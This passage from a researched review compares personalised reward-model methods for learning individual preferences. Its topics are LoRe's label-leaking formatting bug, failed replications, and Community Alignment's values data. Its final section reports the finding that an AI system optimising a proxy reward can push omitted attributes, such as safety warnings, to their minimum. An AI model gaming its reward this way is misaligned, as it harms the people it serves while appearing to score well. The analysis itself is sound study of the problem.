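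Their theory suggests that the number of comparisons each person must supply grows in proportion to K, the number of prototypes, rather than D, the length of the embedding. That would greatly reduce the work for each person, but for people in the training data it requires on the order of D² raters. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, D² is nearly 17 million. The result leaves out constant factors and covers the worst case, so far fewer raters may be enough in practice. Even so, asking little of each person depends on many raters supplying the comparisons used to learn the shared prototypes.

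PAL's most striking result for text comes from Reddit summaries with artificial preferences, where a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. Ten comparisons are plenty to tell which of these opposite rules a new user follows, and after that many from each, PAL predicted 91.6 per cent of their choices, compared with about 55 per cent for a method that treats all new users alike.

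The researchers also tested PAL on real choices between computer-generated images in the Pick-a-Pic collection. PAL predicted 70.5 per cent of them, against 68.0 per cent for PickScore, a leading reward model for images, while training less than a hundredth as many parameters. But they report that PAL beats earlier models even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same ideal point, so the improvement seems to come from a better shared model. Chen and colleagues argue that the data contain little disagreement because raters had strict instructions and a few users were very active.

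### Later comparisons on new users

Researchers proposing rival methods have since retested PReF and PAL. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces VRF, which estimates both each person's weights and how uncertain those weights are. The table gives accuracy at the most diverse setting of PersonalLLM, a benchmark that uses combinations of reward models in place of people.

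| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% |

PReF does well with familiar users but falls more than nine points behind the shared model on new ones, for whom a compact basis is supposed to be most useful. This contradicts the strong results for new users in the original paper. The two studies differ in their data, the underlying language model and who tuned the method, so the failure may not be inherent in PReF. It does show that a basis that fits one group of people can predict another group's preferences poorly. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) also ranks PReF and PAL below its own method on three datasets of personal reviews and explanations, although the "preferred" text there is the one whose wording overlaps more with something the user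 wrote.

On PRISM's real comparisons, the methods perform almost equally well. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the shared model was right 60.1 per cent of the time, PAL 60.8 per cent and VRF 61.8 per cent, averaged over familiar and new participants. They left PReF out of two more detailed tests on new participants, which varied the number of examples and the uncertainty of people's preferences, because its performance was unstable. VRF's lead of 1.7 points over the shared model is larger than the variation between training runs, but it may not come from personalisation, because VRF also uses a training loss that gives uncertain comparisons less influence. With the ordinary loss, VRF's accuracy dropped to 58.2 per cent, below that of the shared model.

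## LoRe and the 2026 re-test on real raters

On PRISM's real comparisons, PAL and VRF beat a shared model by less than two points. In April 2025 Bose and colleagues, from Meta and the University of Washington, reported that LoRe beat a single shared model by ten points, predicting new PRISM participants' choices with 71.0 per cent accuracy after fewer than four example comparisons from each person. In 2026 Eldagla and colleagues reported a fault in LoRe's released code that inflates its accuracy. Using their own method, built to separate shared from individual preferences, they found no gain from personal weights on PRISM or Community Alignment.

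### Weights that add up to one

LoRe takes the 4,096-number embedding that an existing reward model produces for each response and uses a matrix to convert it into K scores, one for each shared reward function. A person's score for the response is a weighted average of these K scores, with personal weights that cannot be negative and must add up to one. The approach comes from recommender systems, which predict what someone will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes.

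Training adjusts the matrix and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. For a new person, LoRe keeps the matrix fixed and estimates only the weights. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 functions and used a validation set to choose the number. With ten functions and 1,000 people, LoRe has about 51,000 adjustable numbers, while the version of PAL they compared it with has more than two million.

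The PRISM test split 1,286 participants into two equal groups. One group's comparisons trained the basis, and the other group stood in for new users. Half of each person's conversations were used for fitting and half for testing.

| Method | Familiar participants | New participants |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| One shared model | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
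| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

PAL matched LoRe on familiar participants but fell below the shared model on new ones. LoRe did no worse on new participants than on familiar ones, even though it had fewer than four comparisons to estimate each new participant's weights.

### Brackets around the losing answer

Eldagla and colleagues found the fault while setting up LoRe as a baseline. The script that prepares the data stores the preferred response as plain text but the rejected response as a Python list, which puts brackets and quotation marks around it. If someone prefers "Take an aspirin" to "See a doctor", the reward model receives `Take an aspirin` and `['See a doctor']`. A model can therefore pick the preferred response just by checking for brackets.

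Testing on held-out comparisons doesn't catch this, because the same script formats those too. Eldagla and colleagues report that every function in the basis converged on the one direction that detects the brackets. When they formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59, no better than the off-the-shelf reward model. They also removed 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because they had no rejected response. The old code had given the model an empty pair of brackets in place of each missing response.

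They corrected a second error. The code took its reference direction from a column in an internal layer of the off-the-shelf reward model, when it should have used the final layer, which produces the score. This could distort the reference baseline and any version of LoRe with a term that keeps the basis close to that reference, though the objective in the published paper has no such term.

The formatting fault most likely affects only the PRISM results. Eldagla and colleagues do not name the dataset when they describe the fault, but they mention elsewhere that they had to recompute their PRISM embeddings because of it. The code that Bose and colleagues released uses separate scripts to prepare PRISM, the Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, so a mistake in one need not occur in the others.

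Bose and colleagues have replied, though apparently only in private and without publishing a correction. Eldagla and colleagues report that their correspondence with the LoRe team indicates that the preprocessing fault explains why the published accuracies are higher than the ones they could reproduce.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the published scores. The brackets reveal the preferred response regardless of the rater, so a single shared model could exploit them as easily as LoRe. Yet the published shared model scored 62.5 per cent on PRISM, averaged over familiar and new participants, and LoRe scored 71.0 rather than 98. The released code may differ from the version that produced the published table, or the fault may have affected only some of the original data. Until someone publishes the details, nobody can say how much of LoRe's 71.0 per cent is genuine.

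Re-runs by other teams are more informative. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings from the same family of reward models as the original study. Lee and colleagues trained a much smaller language model for every method. Each entry below gives the shared model's accuracy, then LoRe's, averaged over familiar and new people.

| Data | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
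|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 62.5 → 71.0 | 64.4 → 63.0 | 60.1 → 60.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per familiar rater | 60.0 → 65.6 | 67.8 → 68.3 | 59.5 → 61.3 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per familiar rater | 63.7 → 66.5 | 68.1 → 68.6 | 60.9 → 61.7 |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 86.4 → 93.8 | not tested | 90.4 → 89.0 |

On PRISM, LoRe's advantage disappears in both re-runs. On Reddit, it remains but shrinks. There, LoRe did better in Cai and colleagues' re-run than in the original study, but the shared model improved much more, from 60.0 to 67.8 per cent with 100 comparisons per rater. Much of LoRe's original lead on Reddit may therefore have come from a poorly fitted shared model rather than from brackets. The PersonalLLM result also reversed, but Lee and colleagues changed the underlying model, so theirs isn't a clean replication.

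### One function for opposite tastes

Eldagla and colleagues call their method Reward Basis Decomposition. It keeps LoRe's shared basis but splits each person's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

The first part, w̄, is the same for everybody, and δ_u is person u's departure from it. If the shared weight on brevity is 0.2, someone with a departure of +0.3 has a weight of 0.5, and someone with −0.7 has a weight of −0.5. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves only w̄, so a researcher can measure the personalisation gain within a single fitted model.

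If e is a response's embedding and V is the matrix whose columns are the K basis directions, the response's score for person u is

eᵀV(w̄ + δ_u).

The method looks for the V, w̄ and δ_u that make the recorded choices most probable, subject to a penalty of

λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × the average of ‖Vδ_u‖² over all people.

The second term penalizes every departure from the shared direction, so a personal weight lowers the total loss only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. Because the basis directions can be recombined without changing any score, Eldagla and colleagues interpret only the complete directions Vw̄ and V(w̄ + δ_u), not individual columns of V.

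The weights may be negative, which LoRe forbids. If brevity is the only function, weights of +0.5 and −0.5 can represent opposite tastes. With non-negative weights, nobody can favour the longer response, and a larger weight only strengthens the preference for short ones. LoRe also requires each person's weights to add up to one, so with a single function everyone's weight is 1 and the LoRe model is the same as the shared model.

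Adding a second function solves the problem. Let the functions be f and −f, with weights a and 1 − a. The score is

a f − (1 − a) f = (2a − 1) f,

which is positive for a = 0.75 and negative for a = 0.25. The same thing works for any two functions, since

a f₁ + (1 − a) f₂ = ½(f₁ + f₂) + (a − ½)(f₁ − f₂).

The first term on the right is the same for everyone, and the second has a personal weight that can be positive or negative. LoRe with K functions is therefore much like one shared direction plus K − 1 signed directions, except that the personal part stays within a fixed range.

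An experiment with artificial users, whose tastes often conflict, confirms the arithmetic. With one function, LoRe's accuracy was 50.9 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for Reward Basis Decomposition. With two functions, LoRe reached 88.8 per cent. LoRe therefore needs one extra function because it can't use negative weights. This disadvantage is minor and can't explain the results on real raters.

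### What personal weights added

For the main test, Eldagla and colleagues used 200 Community Alignment raters who had each supplied at least 50 usable comparisons in English. They fitted bases of rank 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20, five times each. The off-the-shelf reward model was right 64.0 per cent of the time. At ranks 5 and above, Reward Basis Decomposition was on average 3.0 percentage points more accurate than that model, and LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate.

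LoRe did badly because it memorised its training data. It correctly predicted 99.5 per cent of the training comparisons but about 61 per cent of the held-out ones, while Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5 and 67 per cent. When LoRe was limited to one function, which left it little room to memorise, it nearly matched the off-the-shelf model.

When Eldagla and colleagues then set every personal term to zero, accuracy changed by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so all of the improvement came from the shared direction. The margin is the spread between repeated fits and doesn't cover how the result might differ with another 200 raters.

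Removing the penalty λ_δ on the personal terms made no difference beyond the noise, and neither did seven other settings. The penalty could have suppressed those terms, since tuning selected the largest value tried, which left everyone's direction close to the shared one. There was also no gain among the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

The result for new people matters most for annotation. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the basis and shared direction to 140 of the raters, then estimated personal terms for the other 60 from a limited number of comparisons.

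| Comparisons from each new person | Shared direction | Shared direction plus personal terms | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The personal terms never improved predictions. With five or ten comparisons they mostly fitted noise, and even 50 comparisons didn't help. The shared direction was 2.9 points better than the off-the-shelf model for people whose data had not been used to fit it. The best way to predict these 60 people's choices was therefore to use the shared direction alone, without collecting any comparisons from them.

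That conclusion applies to ordinary comparisons. PReF chooses the most informative questions for each person, and a similar procedure might have made 50 answers more informative here.

The evidence from PRISM points the same way but is weaker, because the 1,029 participants whose comparisons trained the model had a median of only 15 held-out comparisons each. The shared direction was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 59.0 per cent for the off-the-shelf model. Eldagla and colleagues also tested each person's choices with a direction fitted to somebody else, and on both datasets the person's own direction did no better.

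### Would the method have noticed?

A method may find no individual differences because it is bad at detecting them. To test for this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users, each of whom likes a few of ten qualities and dislikes a few others. All the users judged responses from the same pool, because if each had received responses written to suit them, a single direction might have performed best by detecting which responses were tailor-made.

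At least two users disagreed about which response was better for 37 per cent of the pairs in this pool. On held-out prompts, one pooled direction was right 52.2 per cent of the time, while each user's own direction was right 91.1 per cent of the time. Users' own directions beat other users' directions by 40 points on average over four runs, compared with roughly zero for the real raters. The method was less good at telling users apart, matching only about half of them to their own planted direction rather than to someone else's.

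The second control used PRISM's real embeddings, with 15 comparisons per person. Eldagla and colleagues split people into two groups and altered the embeddings so that the groups had opposite preferences along one chosen direction. Held-out accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. A separate direction fitted to each person reached 88 per cent, while a single direction fitted to everybody stayed at 57. Fifteen comparisons are therefore enough to reveal a strong individual preference.

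But the planted preference was very strong. Even at the weaker of the two strengths tested, it was half as long as the typical difference between two responses in the embedding. If that typical difference were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each component would be 1/64 of its length, and the planted preference would be 32 times as large as one component. This comparison is rough because real differences are not spread evenly. Still, the control rules out large, simple divisions between people and provides little evidence about modest ones. A test at a tenth of the weaker strength would have been more useful than the second test, which used eight times the weaker strength.

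Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker or differently encoded individual preferences may exist (the taste for paragraphs or lists that gave Movva and colleagues a small gain could be one), and that they tested only two datasets and one underlying model, the Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of model could matter a good deal because its makers trained it on pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues found that features learned without regard to who was choosing could lose the information that separates users. A person's taste may also depend on the subject, in which case one fixed direction per person will miss it.

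### What the shared direction contains

The shared direction is a real regularity in people's choices. When Eldagla and colleagues randomly reversed the labels and fitted it again, accuracy fell to chance on both datasets. They also split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a direction to each. One half's direction predicted the other half's choices with 67.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the other half's own direction.

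The two directions were not very similar as lists of 4,096 numbers, however. Their cosine was 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Many different directions in the embedding evidently rank real responses in nearly the same order, so the numbers in a direction are a poor guide to what people want.

Attempts to identify what the shared direction represents had limited success. Eldagla and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differ in one quality, such as confidence or fluency, and took the average difference between their embeddings as the direction for that quality. The shared direction was closer to seven of their 11 qualities than a random direction would be. But the largest cosine was 0.077, for confidence, which means that confidence accounts for only 0.6 per cent of the shared direction (the square of the cosine), and nearly all of it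 remains unidentified.

The names also depend on which model writes the examples. When a second language model wrote the pairs from identical instructions, the direction for creativity hardly changed, but the new direction for repetition was slightly opposed to the original (a cosine of −0.25). Both sets of examples looked correct on inspection.

The 11 qualities were also far from independent. By a standard measure, their effective rank was about 3.5, and that of the five concerning general quality was 1.5. "Safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98. A list of named qualities can therefore produce a much smaller basis than researchers intended, at least in this embedding.

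"Shared" here means shared within one dataset. The direction fitted to PRISM was right only 59.8 per cent of the time on Community Alignment, below the off-the-shelf model's 63.6 per cent. The direction fitted to Community Alignment itself scored 70.5 per cent, in a separate single fit that did better than the main experiment's 67 per cent average. People in the two projects may want different things, or the prompts and responses may differ too much for one direction to work for both.

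### Methods that report a gain

Two other papers from 2026 reach a more favourable conclusion about personal weights. Both use real people and compare against a shared model, but neither fully isolates the effect of the personal weights.

Meta Reward Modeling, a method from Cai and colleagues, uses only two base functions and trains them together with a set of starting weights. One small adjustment to those weights, based on a few of a person's comparisons, is meant to produce good personal weights. The training gives extra influence to people whose choices the model still predicts badly after that adjustment.

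On PRISM, the method was right 65.3 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for the shared model. Part of that gap comes from newer embeddings. With the older embeddings that most of the rival methods used, the new method scored 64.9 per cent, half a point above the shared model. Cai and colleagues observe that most of the personalised methods they tested barely improve on the shared model. When they dropped their training scheme and fitted each person's weights independently, accuracy was 63.1 per cent, below the shared model. This agrees with what Eldagla and colleagues found.

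The remaining half-point may not come from personalisation. None of the three ablations removes the personal adjustment while keeping the trained functions and starting weights, which is what setting δ_u to zero does in Reward Basis Decomposition. The adjustment also looks tiny. During training on PRISM, it is a single step with a learning rate of 0.001, and Adam, the stated optimiser, normally moves each weight by about that amount on its first step. Unless the base functions produce very large scores, everyone keeps almost the same weights. However, Cai and colleagues report that accuracy on new people rises as they supply more examples, which a purely shared improvement would not explain.

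They also report better results for the people who are hardest to predict. On PRISM, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of participants was 37.9 per cent. Chance alone would produce a group with accuracy about this low. If every participant were equally predictable, at 65 per cent, and had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37 per cent. Small improvements in this figure are therefore weak evidence that the method serves people with minority tastes.

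In the other paper, Lee and colleagues' VRF beat their shared model on PRISM by 1.7 points but scored below it when trained with the ordinary loss. Their results on the other datasets help to interpret this.

| Data | Shared model | VRF, ordinary loss | VRF, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (real participants) | 60.1% | 58.2% | 61.8% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons (real raters) | 60.9% | 61.1% | 62.9% |
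| PersonalLLM, most diverse (artificial users) | 90.4% | 92.6% | 95.3% |

For artificial users, the personal weights help whichever loss is used. For real people, nearly all of the gain depends on the special loss, which reduces the influence of comparisons where the base functions disagree. That loss uses each person's weights, so one can't credit the gain entirely to better shared modelling. The researchers could have separated the two effects by training with the same loss but giving everyone identical weights.

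Their shared model may also have been easy to beat, since it is a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters. *PEBS* (2026) reports that one shared reward model with 7 billion parameters and no personal information reached 64.0 per cent on 278 PRISM participants whose comparisons were not used in training, about three points better than a version with half a billion parameters. When Lee and colleagues gave VRF an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 61.6 per cent. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies selected and paired PRISM's responses differently and Lee and colleagues did not retune their settings for the larger model. But the results suggest that a developer could gain more on PRISM from a better shared model than from personal weights.

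*Rethinking Personalized Generation* directly tests whether fitted weights are personal, using reviews by real customers. It gives each user somebody else's fitted parameters and measures how well the selected responses match text the user wrote. For LoRe, PReF and the other trained methods, this swap changed the score by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test is limited because the model already had the user's profile when it generated the candidate responses, and because nobody had compared two responses and chosen one.

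The Reddit summaries offer the best remaining evidence for a gain on real people. LoRe beat the shared model by 0.5 to 1.8 points in all four re-runs, and Meta Reward Modeling beat it by about one point with the older embeddings. Community Alignment shows no similar gain. The number of comparisons per person can't explain the difference, because the Reddit experiments used 100 or 150 from each familiar rater and the typical Community Alignment rater supplied about 135 for training.

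The task may explain this, because Reddit raters always compared two summaries of a post, so someone who likes longer summaries could apply that preference every time. Community Alignment's raters asked about many subjects, and a preference that matters for one question may be irrelevant to the next. A few raters with unusual habits could also produce a one-point gain, since there were only 40 Reddit raters. Swapping the fitted weights between those raters, as Eldagla and colleagues did with their own raters, would show whether the gain depends on each rater having their own weights.

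## Community Alignment: which values a set of comparisons can reveal

Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal weights on PRISM or Community Alignment. A method can miss differences between people because the responses they compare give them too little to disagree about. The team that built Community Alignment, mostly at Meta, argues that earlier comparison datasets, including PRISM, have this fault, and designed the new dataset to avoid it.

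### When every answer is secular

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer to be told that healing takes time.

Let religious content be 1 for a religious reply and 0 for a secular one, and let w be the weight a person gives it. If both replies are secular, religion contributes w × (0 − 0) = 0 to the difference in scores, whatever w is. A devout person with a weight of 2 and an atheist with a weight of −2 then have the same probability of choosing either reply, and will choose for some other reason, such as length. Movva and colleagues describe such a preference as not measurable.

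The gap is easy to overlook because most fitting methods penalise large weights, so they set a weight to zero when the data contain no evidence about it. A developer who sees a zero weight for religion cannot tell from the weight alone whether people are indifferent to religion or the data contain no evidence either way.

### How two axes came to summarise a world survey

To find out whether existing datasets have such gaps, the researchers needed value differences known to be large. They took two from the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world since the early 1980s.

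The first axis runs from *traditional* to *secular-rational* values. People in traditional societies emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, and tend to reject divorce and abortion. The second runs from *survival* to *self-expression* values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first and trust others relatively little, while those at the self-expression end care more about quality of life, tolerance and having a say in decisions.

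Both axes come from factor analysis, the method behind the Big Five. The surveys contain hundreds of questions, according to Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's book *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*. Inglehart took national averages from the 43 societies surveyed around 1990 and looked for a few factors that could explain them. *Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) reports that two factors accounted for over half of the variance between countries in more than 20 measures of basic values. The same two emerged from the surveys of 1995 to 1998, which added 23 countries. No preference basis described so far has passed as demanding a test of whether its elements reappear in new populations.

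However, the axes summarise countries, and a preference basis has to describe people. Suppose that 80 per cent of people in one country are religious and 80 per cent are proud of their nation, while both figures are 20 per cent in another country. The national averages for religion and pride would be perfectly correlated, so factor analysis would put them on one axis. But within the first country, religious and non-religious people might be equally likely to be proud, so knowing whether someone there is religious would not help to predict their pride.

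Researchers still disagree about how much this matters. Many statisticians want individuals' answers to follow the same pattern in every country before they compare countries. Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reply that patterns among national averages exist in their own right. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, argue that several key arguments in a later defence by Welzel are conceptually and statistically wrong. Whoever is right about countries, developers who want to estimate personal weights need axes on which individuals differ. In *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the World Values Survey's organisers state that human belief systems "boil down to these two major dimensions", a much broader claim than an analysis of national averages can support.

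### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

The researchers therefore checked whether individuals differ on these axes when they choose between chatbot replies. They began with a small study of about 200 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants compared replies that varied on four dimensions, which were the two axes plus individualism versus collectivism and views on gender roles. They could also write the reply they would have liked. The two axes distinguished people's preferences especially well, so the main survey concentrated on them.

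For that survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, chosen to be nationally representative. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast, and each participant saw 20 of them. Every prompt came with four short replies. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers selected the other three to include one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced reply. About 70 per cent of the prompts concerned the two axes. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression reply scored 1, the balanced reply 0.5 and the traditional or survival reply 0. A person's position on each axis was their average score.

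In all five countries, most people's scores were near the middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four quadrants. The researchers had 21 leading models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant.

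The researchers report that the models' answers match only 41 per cent of human preferences. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models do. Each participant saw about 14 prompts across the two axes, or seven on each if they were evenly divided. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default reply, which Americans chose 61 per cent of the time, so the typical American has about three choices left per axis. If people picked at random among the other three replies, their scores over three choices would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so they would also cluster in the middle and spread into all four quadrants. A model's score averages its answers to all the prompts on an axis, which removes most of the noise.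 Comparing two halves of each participant's choices would show how much of the human variation is stable.

The analysis leaves out the choices in which people preferred a model's default reply, which also affects how to interpret the 41 per cent. The researchers had a good reason to omit them, because the default reply usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values and so gave participants two options at that end of the scale. But participants chose the default reply 61 per cent of the time in the United States, 53 in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India, where random choice would give 25. The 41 per cent therefore doesn't show that the other 59 per cent of people are unhappy with the models' answers.

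The most important finding for a preference basis doesn't depend on the human scores. When the researchers drew four answers to a prompt from the same model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, averaged across models, and at least one expressed survival values 30 per cent of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed the wording but did not consistently broaden the values expressed, which mostly stayed the same.

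### Asking one model for several values

Developers usually generate the candidate responses independently, so a model that nearly always gives a secular answer will give several of them. If a model has the same probability q of giving a traditional answer each time, the probability of at least one in four is

1 − (1 − q)⁴.

For this to equal 15 per cent, q must be about 4 per cent. Raising the 15 per cent to 60 per cent would take 23 independent answers to every prompt, too many for anyone to read and compare. In practice it would take more, because some prompts will almost never produce a traditional answer.

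The researchers solved this by requesting all the answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model then writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can produce something different. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53, although the instruction names neither value. With independently drawn answers, a rater would have to judge four times as many sets to see the same number containing a traditional answer.

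One of the prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four independent replies from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When the researchers asked it for replies with diverse values, one suggested that the user might need a break or some company, another offered to talk through the postponed task, a third proposed starting with five minutes of work, and a fourth defended slowing down for its own sake. Choosing among these replies reveals something about how the user feels about work.

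To measure the benefit, the researchers prepared three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o chose the answer in each set that best expressed a given value, and they trained models on those choices. The table covers a small Llama model trained with Direct Preference Optimization. It shows how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model's answers expressed the value better than the original model's, so 50 per cent means the model did not learn to express the value better.

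| Value the model should learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, PRISM's original answers | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using 21 models instead of one made surprisingly little difference, because the models all tend to express the same values. The diverse answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 tests, which covered every combination of four training or prompting methods, two models and the four values. The gains were smallest for secular-rational values, where even the trained models won only 55 to 70 per cent of the time.

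These results fit the simple case of the two secular replies. When GPT-4o detected no difference in values between the best answers, the researchers picked one arbitrarily. Sets of similar answers therefore produced many random labels, and a model cannot learn a value from those.

The experiment used GPT-4o both to label the answers and to judge the results. This is reasonable for testing whether a known preference can be learned, since the judge's errors affect all three sets equally. But the experiment did not involve any person's preferences, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested only two axes. The method might help less with tastes that have little to do with values, such as a liking for short answers.

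It may even hide some of them because, as Movva and colleagues found, Community Alignment's responses vary less in style than PRISM's. Asking for diverse values can also add values to responses where nobody wanted them, which may well explain the unrequested environmental advice that raters disliked in Community Alignment.

### Who compared the answers

The finished dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66 per cent are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Each comparison is a choice among four answers, so it yields three pairs. In the first turn of a conversation, raters saw three answers written to represent diverse values and one default answer. In later turns, all four were meant to be diverse. The median rater made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM.

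At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same answers. However, the model that drafted these shared prompts had instructions to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other subjects. Raters could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but only one person judged each of those. The disagreements that are easiest to study therefore come from the less contentious part of the data.

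The raters are a less representative group than the people in the YouGov survey.

| Country | Raters | Aged 18 to 34 | No education beyond secondary school |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 74% | 15% |
| Brazil | 703 | 51% | 17% |
| United States | 672 | 42% | 8% |
| Italy | 531 | 48% | 16% |
| France | 505 | 45% | 7% |

In India, 69 per cent of the raters were men. Many people over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers published a subset of 2,215 raters that is roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country, but they could not balance it by education.

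All the raters needed some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to be able to check the written explanations. People who speak only Hindi could not have taken part, even though the dataset includes Hindi. The requirement probably excluded some of the people whose values differ most from those of the models.

The 21-category list has a much narrower base, since Vodrahalli and colleagues used only English conversations and had only US residents check the inferred reasons. Some preferences cannot appear in English-only data. A French speaker may care whether a chatbot uses *tu* or *vous*, and a Hindi speaker whether it uses *tum* or *aap*, but English has only "you", so no pair of English answers can differ in this way.

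### Would the same basis work in another country?

In the YouGov survey, people's scores on the two axes had similar distributions in all five countries and varied widely within each. This is some evidence that a basis containing these axes might be useful in all five, and that knowing someone's country would tell a developer little about their weights.

This is almost the reverse of what the axes were built to do. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Inglehart and Wayne Baker reported that members of different religions in the same society differ much less in their values than whole societies do. The Meta team suggests that the everyday prompts explain the contrast. The World Values Survey asks about God, abortion and national pride, and people's views on these rarely affect which productivity tips they prefer. Noisy individual scores may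 also contribute, by making variation within countries look larger than it is. Either way, developers cannot assume that dimensions found in a values survey will work the same way for chatbot replies.

The survey also can't show that the two axes are the main ones in any country. The researchers chose replies that varied along them, so a participant who simply picked the clearest reply still received a score for secular or traditional values. The earlier study, in which people could write their own replies, is better evidence on that point, but it was small and its samples were unrepresentative.

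In the published figures, countries differ most in how often people chose the default reply, from 35 per cent in India to 61 per cent in the United States. Americans may like the default style more, or translation may have made the reply worse, since the researchers wrote the prompts and replies in English first. About half of the Indian participants read them in English and half in Hindi. Comparing these two groups would help separate the effect of language from that of country, although participants chose the language themselves.

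Language can also change the models' answers. Some of the 21 models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. For example, a small Llama model's English introduction to an essay on Wikipedia praised the site's inclusivity and value for civic engagement, while its Hindi introduction emphasised free access and saving time. Preference bases derived from Hindi and English comparisons could therefore differ because the answers differed, even if the raters wanted the same things.

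A more direct test would be to fit a basis to raters' choices in one country and measure its held-out accuracy and personalisation gain in another, using the prompts translated into every Community Alignment language. Eldagla and colleagues used only the English comparisons, about a third of the dataset. Their result therefore doesn't cover the French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi comparisons, which were the main reason for collecting data in five countries.

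## What is lost when preferences are compressed

People can show more of what they value when they judge varied responses, but a compact basis keeps only part of it. This loss does little harm when the basis is used to summarise a dataset. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model to maximise a reward based on it, because the model may raise its score by sacrificing something people value that the basis leaves out.

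### Omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimizing for only some of what people value makes them worse off. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. A developer gives an AI system a *proxy*, a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system raises that score as far as resources allow.

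Suppose a reply to a medical question has room for nine lines, divided among instructions (a), background (b) and safety warnings (c). Its true value is √a + √b + √c, so each extra line of one kind adds less than the one before. The proxy leaves out the warnings and equals √a + √b.

| Lines of instructions, background, warnings | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
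| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises the true value, because five lines of warnings were too many. After the equal split, the proxy keeps rising but the true value falls. By the end, the proxy is 50 per cent above its starting value and the true value is 16 per cent below its own.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its score is at its minimum there. For example, if the score counts instructions but not warnings, the system could score higher by replacing some of any remaining warning text with instructions.

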